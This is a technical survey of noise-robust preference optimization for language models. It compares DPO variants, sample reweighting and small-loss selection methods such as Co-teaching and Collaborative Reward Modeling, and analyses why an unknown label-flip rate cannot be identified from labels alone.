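# Preference optimization with noisy labels and no known noise rate: robust losses, reweighting and discarding of comparisons

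## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and wrong labels

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. In this stage, the model learns from comparisons. An annotator, either a person or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the label form a preference pair. Public datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs, and some have flipped labels, which mark the less preferred answer as the preferred one. The share of flipped labels in a dataset is its noise rate, written η. People who train models on these datasets rarely know η. A method is noise-rate-agnostic if it handles flipped labels without taking η as an input. Most such methods modify the loss function of direct preference optimization (DPO).

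### From comparisons to a loss

The usual link between labels and quality is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and it makes the chance that an annotator prefers the first answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

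Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Under this model, then, labels vary even when nobody makes a mistake.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. If y_w is the answer labelled as preferred and y_l is the other, training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which pushes the reward for y_w above the reward for y_l. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to tune the language model to write answers that score well. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before this stage.

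Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution: the best language model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The difference in rewards therefore becomes a quantity that anyone can compute from the language model's own probabilities, the margin:

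g = β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

Here π_θ is the model in training. The margin measures how much more strongly this model favours the answer labelled as preferred than the reference does. A negative margin means the model contradicts the label. The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(g).

Because the derivative of σ(g) is σ(g)σ(−g), the derivative of −log σ(g) is −σ(−g). The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

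−β · σ(−g) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. The factor σ(−g), called the gradient weight, determines how strongly the pair affects the update.

| Margin g | Loss −log σ(g) | Gradient weight σ(−g) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (model agrees with the label) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 (no preference) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
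| −1 (mild contradiction) | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −4 (strong contradiction) | 4.02 | 0.98 |

At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has margin 0. The model then learns what the correct labels have in common, which raises the margins on correctly labelled pairs and shrinks their weights. Margins on flipped pairs tend to fall, so their weights grow. If 20% of the labels are wrong, and the correct pairs have reached margin 3 while the flipped pairs have fallen to −4, each flipped pair has about twenty times the gradient weight of a correct pair, and the flipped pairs together supply about 84% of the total.

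When Rafailov and colleagues trained with a naive version of the objective that lacked the weight, the language model could degenerate. If the labels are correct, it also makes sense to focus training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. But Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that a strongly negative margin may also mean that the label is wrong, in which case DPO amplifies the error. The margin alone cannot distinguish a flipped pair from a difficult pair with a correct label.

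In theory, random flips, which are errors spread evenly over all pairs, weaken the model's preferences but don't reverse them. Liang and colleagues prove that if annotators would truly prefer y₁ with probability P, and random flips affect a share η of the labels, with η below one half, then the model that minimises the expected DPO loss prefers y₁ with probability P + (1 − 2P)η. For P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, that is 0.74. However, the result concerns an average over unlimited data, while a real training set often has only one label per pair, which a large network can memorise.

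### Where wrong labels come from, and how many there are

The abstract of *RE-PO*, a paper on inferring which labels are correct, lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise, and low-effort or even adversarial feedback. Some of these, such as careless clicking, plausibly produce nearly random flips, but others do not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names verbosity bias (longer answers look more helpful) and confidence bias (a fluent wrong answer wins), along with conflicts between harmlessness and helpfulness and annotators whose standards drift over time. Language models used as annotators have similar failings. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a tendency to favour long but factually incorrect answers.

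Biases like these cause feature-dependent flips, which concentrate on pairs with certain properties. Unlike random flips, they can reverse the learned preference on those pairs. For example, a dataset may have a modest overall noise rate even though annotators mislabel 60% of the pairs that set a long wrong answer against a short right one. If the true preference on those pairs is 0.9 for the right answer, the formula above gives 0.42, so the trained model would prefer the wrong answer.

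Estimates of the noise rate differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab on five public datasets and counted the samples it flagged. Cleanlab is a software package that flags labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Annotators | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
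| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The two large figures probably overstate how many labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues work with scores for single answers, and their sample count for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, is nearly twice its roughly 170,000 comparisons. A mediocre answer can be the better of two bad ones, and a classifier that sees it without the other answer may well disagree with a correct label. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half of a balanced set of labels, so the 47.8% for SHP could reflect a weak classifier as easily as bad annotation.

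Other figures for HH-RLHF are lower but still large. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites earlier reports that more than 25% of the dataset's feedback is inconsistent, and Liang and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 40% from studies of human and machine annotators.

Agreement between people gives a rough check on how often labels are wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues had volunteers compare summaries of forum posts, two people agreed on 65% of comparisons between the outputs of two good systems, and on 87% when one system was clearly worse. If every comparison had one right answer and each person erred independently, those figures would imply individual error rates of about 23% and 7%. The assumption of one right answer is doubtful when the summaries are close in quality, because some of the disagreement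 will then be a difference of taste.

People also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator rated in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human preference scores. The median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator did so on about a third. These differences are not necessarily errors, because similar prompts can still differ in ways that matter, but they make a single label weak evidence of what the annotator prefers. The estimates do not support a single noise rate even for one dataset, since those for HH-RLHF include both 25% and 39%.

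### The injected-flip test and the win rate

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real dataset are flipped, so experimenters flip some themselves. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It starts from UltraFeedback, whose labels derive from a language model's ratings, and swaps the two answers in each training pair independently, with a fixed probability of 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30%. A shared random seed ensures that every method trains on the same corrupted data. Other experiments use probabilities up to 40%.

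Most experimenters measure how good the trained model is with a win rate. The model answers prompts that it did not see in training, and a judge, usually a strong language model, compares each answer with a baseline answer to the same prompt. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. Win rates from different papers are seldom comparable because the baseline varies. It can be a text by a person, the dataset's preferred answer, or another model's output.

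Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and noticed that, with a simple instruction, it favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did. Against one fixed opponent, the DPO model won 47% of comparisons under the simple instruction, 54% when the instruction also asked about conciseness, and 58% when people judged. GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, which is the main reason to use it as a judge.

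A few experiments avoid using a judge. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier to define the true reward. They kept only pairs whose two continuations differed clearly in reward, so that the labels were clean to begin with, and then flipped 40% of the labels at random. The noise rate is therefore known and the true reward can be measured directly, but the task is far simpler than dialogue.

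Ordinary datasets already contain wrong labels, so the injected noise rate is not the total rate. Flipping 30% of the labels in a dataset that already has 20% wrong leaves 38% wrong, because some of the flips correct existing errors. The "clean" condition in such a test is the dataset as published, with its original errors. A more serious limitation is that the injected flips are random, so a good result is little evidence of how a method handles verbosity bias and similar biases. A judge that favors long answers may even give a model a higher score for having learned that bias.

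### Two corrections that need a noise rate

If the noise rate η were known, one could build it into the loss. Two standard baselines correct the loss this way, using a constant ε that the user chooses and that may differ from the true η.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, applies label smoothing. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε and mixes the losses for the two directions:

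L_cDPO = (1 − ε) · [−log σ(g)] + ε · [−log σ(−g)]

The gradient weight becomes σ(−g) − ε. With ε = 0.1, it reaches zero at a margin g of about 2.2 and turns negative beyond that, which keeps the model from becoming overconfident in any label. The loss gives little protection against a flipped label when the model already ranks the pair correctly, because at a margin of −4 subtracting ε lowers the weight only from 0.98 to 0.88.

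Robust DPO (rDPO), the method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts the reverse loss and rescales:

L_rDPO = {(1 − ε) · [−log σ(g)] − ε · [−log σ(−g)]} / (1 − 2ε)

When ε equals η and the flips are random, this loss averaged over the flips equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. Its gradient weight is σ(−g) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is larger than DPO's on every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that flipped pairs therefore push the model harder in the wrong direction. The method relies on the correctly labeled majority to outweigh them.

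The effect of a wrong ε on rDPO and cDPO can be calculated for the earlier pair, where the true preference for y₁ is 0.9 and random flips at η = 0.2 leave it winning 74% of the recorded labels. Minimising the expected rDPO loss gives y₁ the probability (0.74 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), while cDPO gives 0.74(1 − ε) + 0.26ε.

| ε supplied (true η = 0.2) | Preference under cDPO | Preference under rDPO |
|---|---|---|
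| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.10 (no minimum) |

When ε is too low, rDPO removes only part of the distortion but is still closer to the truth than DPO. When ε is too high, it overshoots, here to a probability of 1.10. Since no such probability exists, no finite margin minimises the loss, and training can lower it forever by making the model more certain. Pairs with a true preference nearer to 0.5 still have a finite solution, but it exaggerates the preference. cDPO's errors are less extreme because every value of ε pulls the preference towards 0.5, but even the correct ε takes it further from 0.9 than plain DPO does.

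rDPO has drawbacks even when ε is correct. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean data, or about 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. Their guarantee also holds only on average over label flips. For a single recorded pair, the rDPO weight stays positive at every margin, so a model that can memorise individual pairs can lower the loss without limit.

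The proofs assume that the noise rate is known. For practical use, Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing ε by cross-validation. On HH-RLHF they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. But the held-out labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, and 0.1 is far below both published estimates of the dataset's noise rate. The chosen ε is therefore best treated as a tuning constant, not an estimate of η. η cannot be determined from the labels alone, because a 74% majority could result from a strong preference with many flipped labels or a milder preference with none.

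## What can be learned when the noise rate is unknown

A noise-rate-agnostic method takes neither the noise rate η nor a guess at it as an input. This excludes cDPO and rDPO, which both require a constant ε for the rate. Researchers use the term for four different ways of handling the unknown rate.

Some loss functions are minimized by the same model at every noise rate η below one half. This holds for symmetric losses, whose values for a label and for the reversed label always add up to the same constant, because random flips only rescale the average loss and shift it by a constant. Hölder-DPO, from Fujisawa and colleagues, estimates η from the noisy data after training. ROPO drops a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest loss. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) introduced RW-DPO, which reduces a pair's weight once the model's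 disagreement with its label passes a threshold. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), instead reduces a pair's weight smoothly as its loss grows.

Apart from the symmetric losses, each of these methods has a constant that does some of the work of the missing rate.

| Method | Constant | What it controls | How its developers set it | Clean labels |
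|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPO | ρ | share of pairs to drop | chosen in advance; 20% in one test on summaries | not an input |
| Dr. DPO | β′ | how fast weight falls as loss rises | chosen in advance; 0.5 is cautious, 2 is trusting | not an input |
| Hölder-DPO | γ | how little influence an unlikely label keeps | 2.0 in the main experiments | not an input |
| RW-DPO | c | how strong a contradiction must be before a pair loses weight | lowest loss on validation data | used in the simulations |

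ρ is the closest substitute for η, since the natural share to drop is the share that is wrong. Liang and colleagues allow for a ρ below the true noise rate, which is one reason they pair the dropping of pairs with a loss that tolerates the errors left behind. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses a budget in a similar role. It analyses an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels, and its guarantees hold for every attack within that budget, though only for a simplified log-linear model.

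The link between β′ and η is looser. Wu and colleagues object that estimating the noise explicitly is resource-intensive and may miss complex patterns of error. Their loss instead multiplies each pair's gradient by a factor proportional to e^(−loss/β′). The factor for a pair with a loss of 4 is 0.03% of the factor for a pair with near-zero loss at β′ = 0.5, and 14% at β′ = 2. Neither value of β′ corresponds to a particular noise rate, but a user who expects many flips has reason to choose the lower one.

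A method that estimates the noise rate η can still depend on the constant γ. When Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a film-review task, the estimate was 24% with γ = 2 and 44% with γ = 8.

Luo and colleagues measure c in standard deviations of the margins. In their simulations, they chose c and a second constant by the loss on validation pairs with clean labels, which users of such a method usually lack. Anyone who has clean labels for a sample of pairs can measure η directly by comparing them with the recorded labels. For their language-model experiment, Luo and colleagues tried three values of c with 20% of the labels flipped and used the best one for every other noise rate. They also advise users to be suspicious if the method reverses many more labels than were plausibly flipped, which requires a rough guess at η.

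### Why labels alone do not fix the rate

Suppose annotators truly prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability 0.9, and random flips affect 25% of the labels. Then y₁ wins 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the recorded comparisons. If the true preference is 0.7 and there are no flips, y₁ also wins 70%. The labels have the same distribution in both cases, so more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

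More generally, if y₁ wins a share q of the labels and its true preference is P, the noise rate is η = (P − q)/(2P − 1). For q = 0.7 there is a whole range of solutions:

| True preference for y₁ | Noise rate that gives 70% |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 25% |
| 1.0 | 30% |

A true preference of 0.1 with 75% flips fits as well. Only the assumption that most labels are right excludes it.

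The labels set an upper limit on the noise rate η, but no lower limit above zero. If flips are random, η cannot exceed the share of labels that go against the majority, which is 30% when 70% of labels agree. The tightest limit comes from the kind of pair with the most lopsided labels. With only one label per pair, a model must estimate even the 70% by pooling similar pairs.

Any method that uses only the labels must therefore produce the same model from both datasets, so it cannot return 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. A loss can have the same minimum at every noise rate only if that minimum depends on which answer is better but not on how much better it is.

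### Assumptions that break the tie

Researchers in image classification have worked on the same problem for longer. They have to estimate a noise transition matrix, which gives the probability that an annotator records one class when the truth is another. Liang and colleagues point out that for preference pairs the matrix reduces to a single number, because swapping the order of the two answers also swaps the two classes.

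*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) describes how extra constraints or several labels per example can make the problem identifiable. One such constraint is that the data contain anchor points, examples whose clean labels are certain. A rough counterpart for preferences would be a pair of answers to a sum, one right and one wrong. If everyone truly prefers the right answer and 10% of the labels favour the wrong one, then η is 10% on such pairs. If flips are random and equally likely on every pair, η is 10% throughout the data, but annotators who rarely misjudge arithmetic may often misjudge long essays.

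*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) chooses, from the explanations that fit the data, the one with the "cleanest" true classes. It assumes that the data contain clear examples of each class, called prototypes, which is reasonable for photographs of handwritten digits. If the most lopsided kind of pair in a preference dataset were split 70/30, the same rule would put η at 30% and leave no room for real disagreement. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) compares each example's label with those of its two nearest neighbours and estimates the noise rate from how often they agree. This requires neighbours to share the same true label, so preference data would need a measure of similarity under which similar pairs have the same better answer.

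Collecting more labels for each pair seems to be the most direct solution. If the labels report a shared truth, three informative labels are both necessary and sufficient to identify an example's own noise matrix, according to *InstanT* (2023). In the two-class case, labels that are no better than a coin toss are not informative. Preferences may not have a shared truth, so this result may not apply to them.

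Suppose every pair has one right answer. In one dataset, that answer is y₁ on 90% of the pairs and each annotator errs independently 25% of the time, so three annotators all agree on 44% of the pairs (0.75³ + 0.25³). In another, the right answer is y₁ on 70% of the pairs and nobody errs, so they agree on all of them. Repeated labels can therefore distinguish the two datasets. Now suppose instead that 90% and 70% are the probabilities that an annotator prefers y₁ on any given pair, with the same error rates as before. Each label then favors y₁ with probability 0.7 in both datasets, so three labels agree on 37% of the pairs in both (0.7³ + 0.3³), and no number of additional labels would distinguish them.

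The Bradley-Terry model can also help distinguish flipped labels from weaker true preferences, if one takes its exact formula literally. Consider three answers A, B and C to one prompt, where A beats B in 70% of the labels and B beats C in 70%. Reward differences add up, so without flips A should beat C in 84% of the labels. The same 70% rates arise if both true preference probabilities are 0.9 and the flip rate η is 25%, but then A should beat C in only 74%. The test needs many labels on the same three answers, and it depends on the model having the right curve from reward differences to preference probabilities. A slightly different curve could produce 74% without any flips.

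Hölder-DPO's estimate depends on an assumption of this kind. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the model can represent the true preferences exactly and that, near the true parameters, σ(g)^γ averages close to zero over flipped pairs. With γ = 2, a flipped pair whose true preference was 0.9 contributes 0.01, which fits the assumption well. One whose true preference was 0.6 contributes 0.16, and even with its label intact it would contribute only 0.36. The assumption is therefore plausible when the flipped pairs are clear-cut but doubtful when they are close.

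RW-DPO requires most labels to be reliable and the initial DPO fit to point in roughly the right direction. Luo and colleagues expect random flips to preserve that direction in a symmetric design, but they show that a minority of feature-dependent flips can make it wrong. If the flips make the recorded labels consistently follow a different reward function, the initial DPO fit moves towards that function, and RW-DPO stays near it.

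### How much one contradicted label reveals

Even with a known noise rate, a single label gives limited evidence about whether it is flipped. Suppose someone knows the true reward gap between two answers, and the label favours the answer with the lower reward. Call the gap m, the size of the contradiction. There are two explanations. The annotator may really have preferred the lower-reward answer, which Bradley-Terry allows with probability σ(−m). Or the annotator preferred the other answer and the label is flipped. Bayes' rule gives

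P(flipped | contradicted) = ησ(m) / [ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)] = 1 / (1 + ((1 − η)/η) · e^(−m))

In other words, the odds of a flip start at η/(1 − η), and the contradiction multiplies them by e^m.

| Size of contradiction m | η = 0.05 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 13% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 51% | 83% | 93% |
| 5 | 89% | 97% | 99% |

When the true rewards contradict a label by a margin m, the label is more likely to be flipped than genuine only if m exceeds log((1 − η)/η). This threshold is 2.9 for a noise rate η of 5%, 1.4 for 20% and 0.4 for 40%, so at 20% a label contradicted by a margin of 1 is still more likely to be genuine. A user who picks a threshold on disagreement therefore implicitly assumes a noise rate, even if the method does not take one as an input.

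In practice the true gap is unknown, and the model's margin is a rough substitute. Luo and colleagues measure c in standard deviations because margins grow as training sharpens the model, so a fixed threshold on the raw margin would flag more and more pairs. The model also has to be accurate before its losses separate good labels from bad ones. Liang and colleagues calculate that with η = 0.3 and true preferences of 0.6, the model's predicted preferences must be within 4 percentage points of the DPO optimum to guarantee that a flipped pair has a higher loss than an unflipped one.

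A better-trained model does not remove the problem, because there is a limit that holds even when the true rewards are known. In their Proposition 1, Luo and colleagues consider one label on a pair with true reward gap |d|, which is equally likely to be flipped or intact. They prove that the smallest possible chance of misclassifying it is

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The only information the label adds is whether it agrees with the true ranking, so the best rule is to call it flipped when it disagrees. This rule is wrong when an intact label disagrees or a flipped label agrees, each of which happens with probability σ(−|d|). The minimum error is therefore 27% at a gap |d| of 1, 5% at a gap of 3 and 0.7% at a gap of 5.

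The noise rate η is usually below one half, which changes the minimum error slightly, to the smaller of η and 1/(1 + e^|d|). At η = 0.2, no rule does better than leaving every label alone on pairs with a gap |d| below 1.4.

Luo and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the result to a dataset of n pairs. If every gap is at least (1 + ε) log n, for some fixed ε above zero, the chance of identifying all the flips correctly approaches one as n grows. If a fixed fraction of the pairs have gaps below some constant, and half of the labels are flipped at random, that chance approaches zero for any method given one label per pair. A gap of log n corresponds to odds of n to 1, so for the 19,852 pairs in their language-model experiment, annotators would have to choose the better answer about 19,852 times for each time they chose the worse one. Few comparisons between two fluent answers are so one-sided. With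 100 pairs at a gap of 3, the chance of getting every one right is below 1%.

However, training does not require finding every flipped label. Suppose 100 pairs have a gap of 3, and 20 of them have flipped labels. Flagging every contradicted label would catch about 19 of the 20 flipped labels and about 4 of the 80 intact ones. At a gap of 1, the same rule would flag about 15 flipped labels and 22 intact ones, so most of the flagged labels would be genuine preferences.

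### Annotation errors and ordinary variation

Those genuine preferences can make up a large part of what looks like noise. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of annotators. They took 1,000 prompts, generated 600 answers to each with a smaller language model, and formed 300,000 pairs. In one version of the dataset, they always labeled the answer with the higher reward as preferred. In the other, they drew each label once from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The labels differed on 33.6% of the pairs, although no flips had been injected.

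A detector that treated every label that contradicts the reward ranking as an error would therefore put the noise rate at about a third when η is zero. The figure is high because many pairs have close rewards. If all the gaps were equal, a gap of about 0.7 would produce the same figure. It also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, since doubling every score would keep the ranking but reduce the variation, so it is not an estimate of how often people vary.

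Aouad and colleagues then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and measured how much the large model's reward improved. With noiseless labels, the largest improvement grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This fit explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest model. The trend persisted with the varied labels, where the fit explained 95.1%, though a plain log M curve fitted slightly better.

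This shows that reward models can keep learning from data in which a third of the labels go against the ranking. The variation may still do harm, because how well a curve fits is little guide to its height, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. The setting is also favourable, since the labels follow exactly the formula that the training loss assumes.

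A model learns the size of the reward gap from how often ordinary variation makes the worse answer win. Luo and colleagues observe that clear-cut pairs establish the direction of the preferences, but that their strength can be estimated only from close pairs. A flipped label on a close pair looks the same as ordinary variation, so frequent flips on close pairs bias every estimate of strength, including RW-DPO's.

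*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) distinguishes noise from preference differently, counting subjectivity, inconsistent behaviour and changes of mind over time as noise in the preferences themselves. It argues that more data is unlikely to resolve this noise. That is convincing for biases that annotators share or for standards that drift, but independent variation of the Bradley-Terry kind averages out over enough comparisons. Its method, DPO-PRO, makes training robust to errors in the recorded preference probabilities without trying to decide which labels are wrong.

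Methods that try to decide which labels are wrong can distort a dataset that has no errors. In the example with a true preference of 70% and no flipped labels, discarding half of the labels that contradict the majority raises the apparent preference to 82%, and discarding all of them raises it to 100%.

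## Small-loss selection, from image classification to reward models

The practice of discarding labels that a model contradicts comes from image classification. It relies on neural networks learning simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual examples. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found this order in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, where they compared training on real images, taken from the MNIST handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, with training on data partly replaced with noise.

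If most labels are right, the shared patterns that a model learns early mainly reflect correct labels, so for a while wrongly labelled examples tend to have a higher loss. Small-loss selection uses this early-learning effect by training only on the examples with the lowest current loss.

*MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) trains a second network to decide which examples the main network should learn from. Without clean data to train the second network, it must use a fixed rule instead, usually the self-paced rule, which keeps the examples on which the main network's loss is low.

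### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, use two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each small batch of training examples:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example in the batch.
2. Each network selects the share R of the batch with the lowest loss.
3. Each network takes a training step on the examples that the other network selected.

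The share R depends on the epoch T, where an epoch is one pass over the training data:

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

With τ = 0.45, the networks keep 77.5% of each batch in epoch 5, and 55% from epoch 10 until training ends at epoch 200. Keeping nearly everything at the start is safe because the networks have not yet memorised anything. The share kept has to fall before they begin to memorise the wrong labels.

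Han and colleagues set τ to the noise rate, which they knew because they had injected the errors themselves. Where it is unknown, they suggest inferring it from validation data. They also tested the effect of a wrong τ on the accuracy of digit recognition:

| Wrong labels | τ = 0.5 × noise rate | τ = noise rate | τ = 1.25 × noise rate | τ = 1.5 × noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all other digits | 94.9% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
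| 50%, spread over all other digits | 75.9% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |
| 45%, always one particular other digit | 66.7% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 69.5% |

Dropping a somewhat larger fraction of examples than the noise rate worked best in every row. The filter is imperfect, so the extra dropping probably removes wrong labels it would otherwise miss. This does little harm on MNIST, because the 60,000 training images contain thousands of similar examples of each digit.

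### What changes with preference pairs

Random errors are more harmful in preference data because a pair has only two possible labels. With ten classes and 50% wrong labels spread evenly, the right class gets 50% of the labels and each wrong class about 6%. With two classes and 40% flips, the split is 60 to 40. The closest image test is therefore the one where 45% of the labels are for one particular wrong class. Self-paced MentorNet did worse on that test than in the other two conditions on all three of the image datasets Han and colleagues used.

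Image classification also assumes that each picture has one right label. When preferences are probabilistic, many labels that contradict an accurate model on close pairs are genuine, but small-loss selection discards them along with the flipped ones. A model that has exactly learned a true preference probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 on a label for the favoured answer and 1.20 on a label for the other, whether or not the label is flipped.

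Preference training usually lasts only a few epochs, so the Co-teaching schedule does not transfer directly. In a two-epoch run with τ = 0.2, the formula above would never drop more than 4% of a batch. An advantage of the short run is that, during the first epoch, the model computes its loss on each pair before training on it, so a low loss cannot come from memorising the label. For the same reason, though, selection has less memorisation to prevent.

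In DPO, every pair starts with a margin of zero and therefore the same loss, log 2, so a filter that drops 20% of the first batch chooses the pairs arbitrarily. An untrained image classifier's losses don't identify wrong labels either, but Co-teaching drops very few examples in its first epoch. A DPO method needs a similar delay, counted in training steps.

### Confirmation bias

A model that selects its own training data tends to keep the pairs that agree with its mistakes. Suppose long answers are better in most of a dataset, so the model soon learns to favour length. Suppose also that in 100 pairs the long answer is wrong and the short one is right, and that 30 of these pairs have flipped labels. The model's preference for length matches the 30 flipped labels and contradicts the 70 correct ones, so the correct pairs have higher loss. If selection discards 40 of them, flipped labels rise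 from 30% to 50% of the remaining pairs, which together no longer push the model away from favouring length. The early-learning effect does not prevent this, because length is itself a simple pattern.

This risk applies to any method in which the model filters its training data by its own loss, including ROPO. Han and colleagues therefore have the two networks exchange their selections. Networks with different starting weights should make different mistakes, so an error in one network's selection does not feed straight back into that network.

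How much the exchange helps probably depends on the kind of error. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) concludes that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes similar evidence that networks that generalise come to resemble one another more in their deep layers than networks that memorise do. Two networks should therefore memorise random flips differently, so each may be able to filter out what the other has memorised. But both would learn a bias that runs through the data, such as a preference for length, and would then keep the pairs that agree with it.

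Han and colleagues' comparison of Co-teaching with self-paced MentorNet roughly indicates how much the exchange helps. On CIFAR-10 with 20% evenly spread label errors, plain training reached 76.3% accuracy, MentorNet 80.8% and Co-teaching 82.3%. A method that corrects the loss with an estimated noise matrix reached 84.6%. The exchange made a large difference when 45% of the labels named one particular wrong class. Co-teaching then reached 72.6%, compared with 58.1% for MentorNet and 49.5% for plain training.

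### Collaborative Reward Modeling

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) applies the exchange to reward models. Its method, Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), adds a curriculum, in which the models see easy pairs before hard ones. At the start of each epoch, one model ranks all pairs by margin, from largest to smallest. The two models then go through the data in batches, and each trains on the pairs with the lowest loss under the other model. The share they drop from each batch is fixed in advance.

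Zhang and colleagues built both models on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, and trained them for two epochs on HH-RLHF with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. The share dropped was 20%, 20% and 30% respectively. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons for testing reward models, was as follows:

| Training method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
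| Plain reward model | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model, curriculum, no filter | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| One model filtering by its own loss | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Two models filtering for each other, no curriculum | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Full CRM | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result of self-filtering to confirmation bias, but they don't make clear whether that variant also used the curriculum. If it did, filtering by its own loss lowered the model's score by 3.9 points at 40% flips. If it didn't, self-filtering still beat plain training by 3.1 points, and the result is little evidence of confirmation bias, since it shows only that exchanging selections works better.

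Removing flipped labels explains only part of CRM's advantage. The curriculum without a filter gives 7.1 of the 9.9 points gained at 40% flips, and the total gain is larger, 11.1 points, with no added flips. Errors already present in HH-RLHF could account for some of that gain, but almost all of it comes from RewardBench's reasoning questions, where accuracy rises from 63.6% to 82.3% while the chat and safety scores change by less than two points. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, CRM scores 61.1% at 40% flips, compared with 60.0% for plain training.

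Zhang and colleagues also report gains on other datasets. However, the published baseline scores for models trained on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped are identical to those for HH-RLHF with no flips in every RewardBench category. This looks like a copying error, so that UltraFeedback comparison is best ignored.

The curriculum and the filter also partly work against each other. If the batches follow the ranking, the last ones consist mostly of pairs that the ranking model contradicts. The filter removes the same share of every batch, so with a drop share of 30%, the models still train on 70% of the pairs in these last batches and lose 30% of the least doubtful pairs in the first ones.

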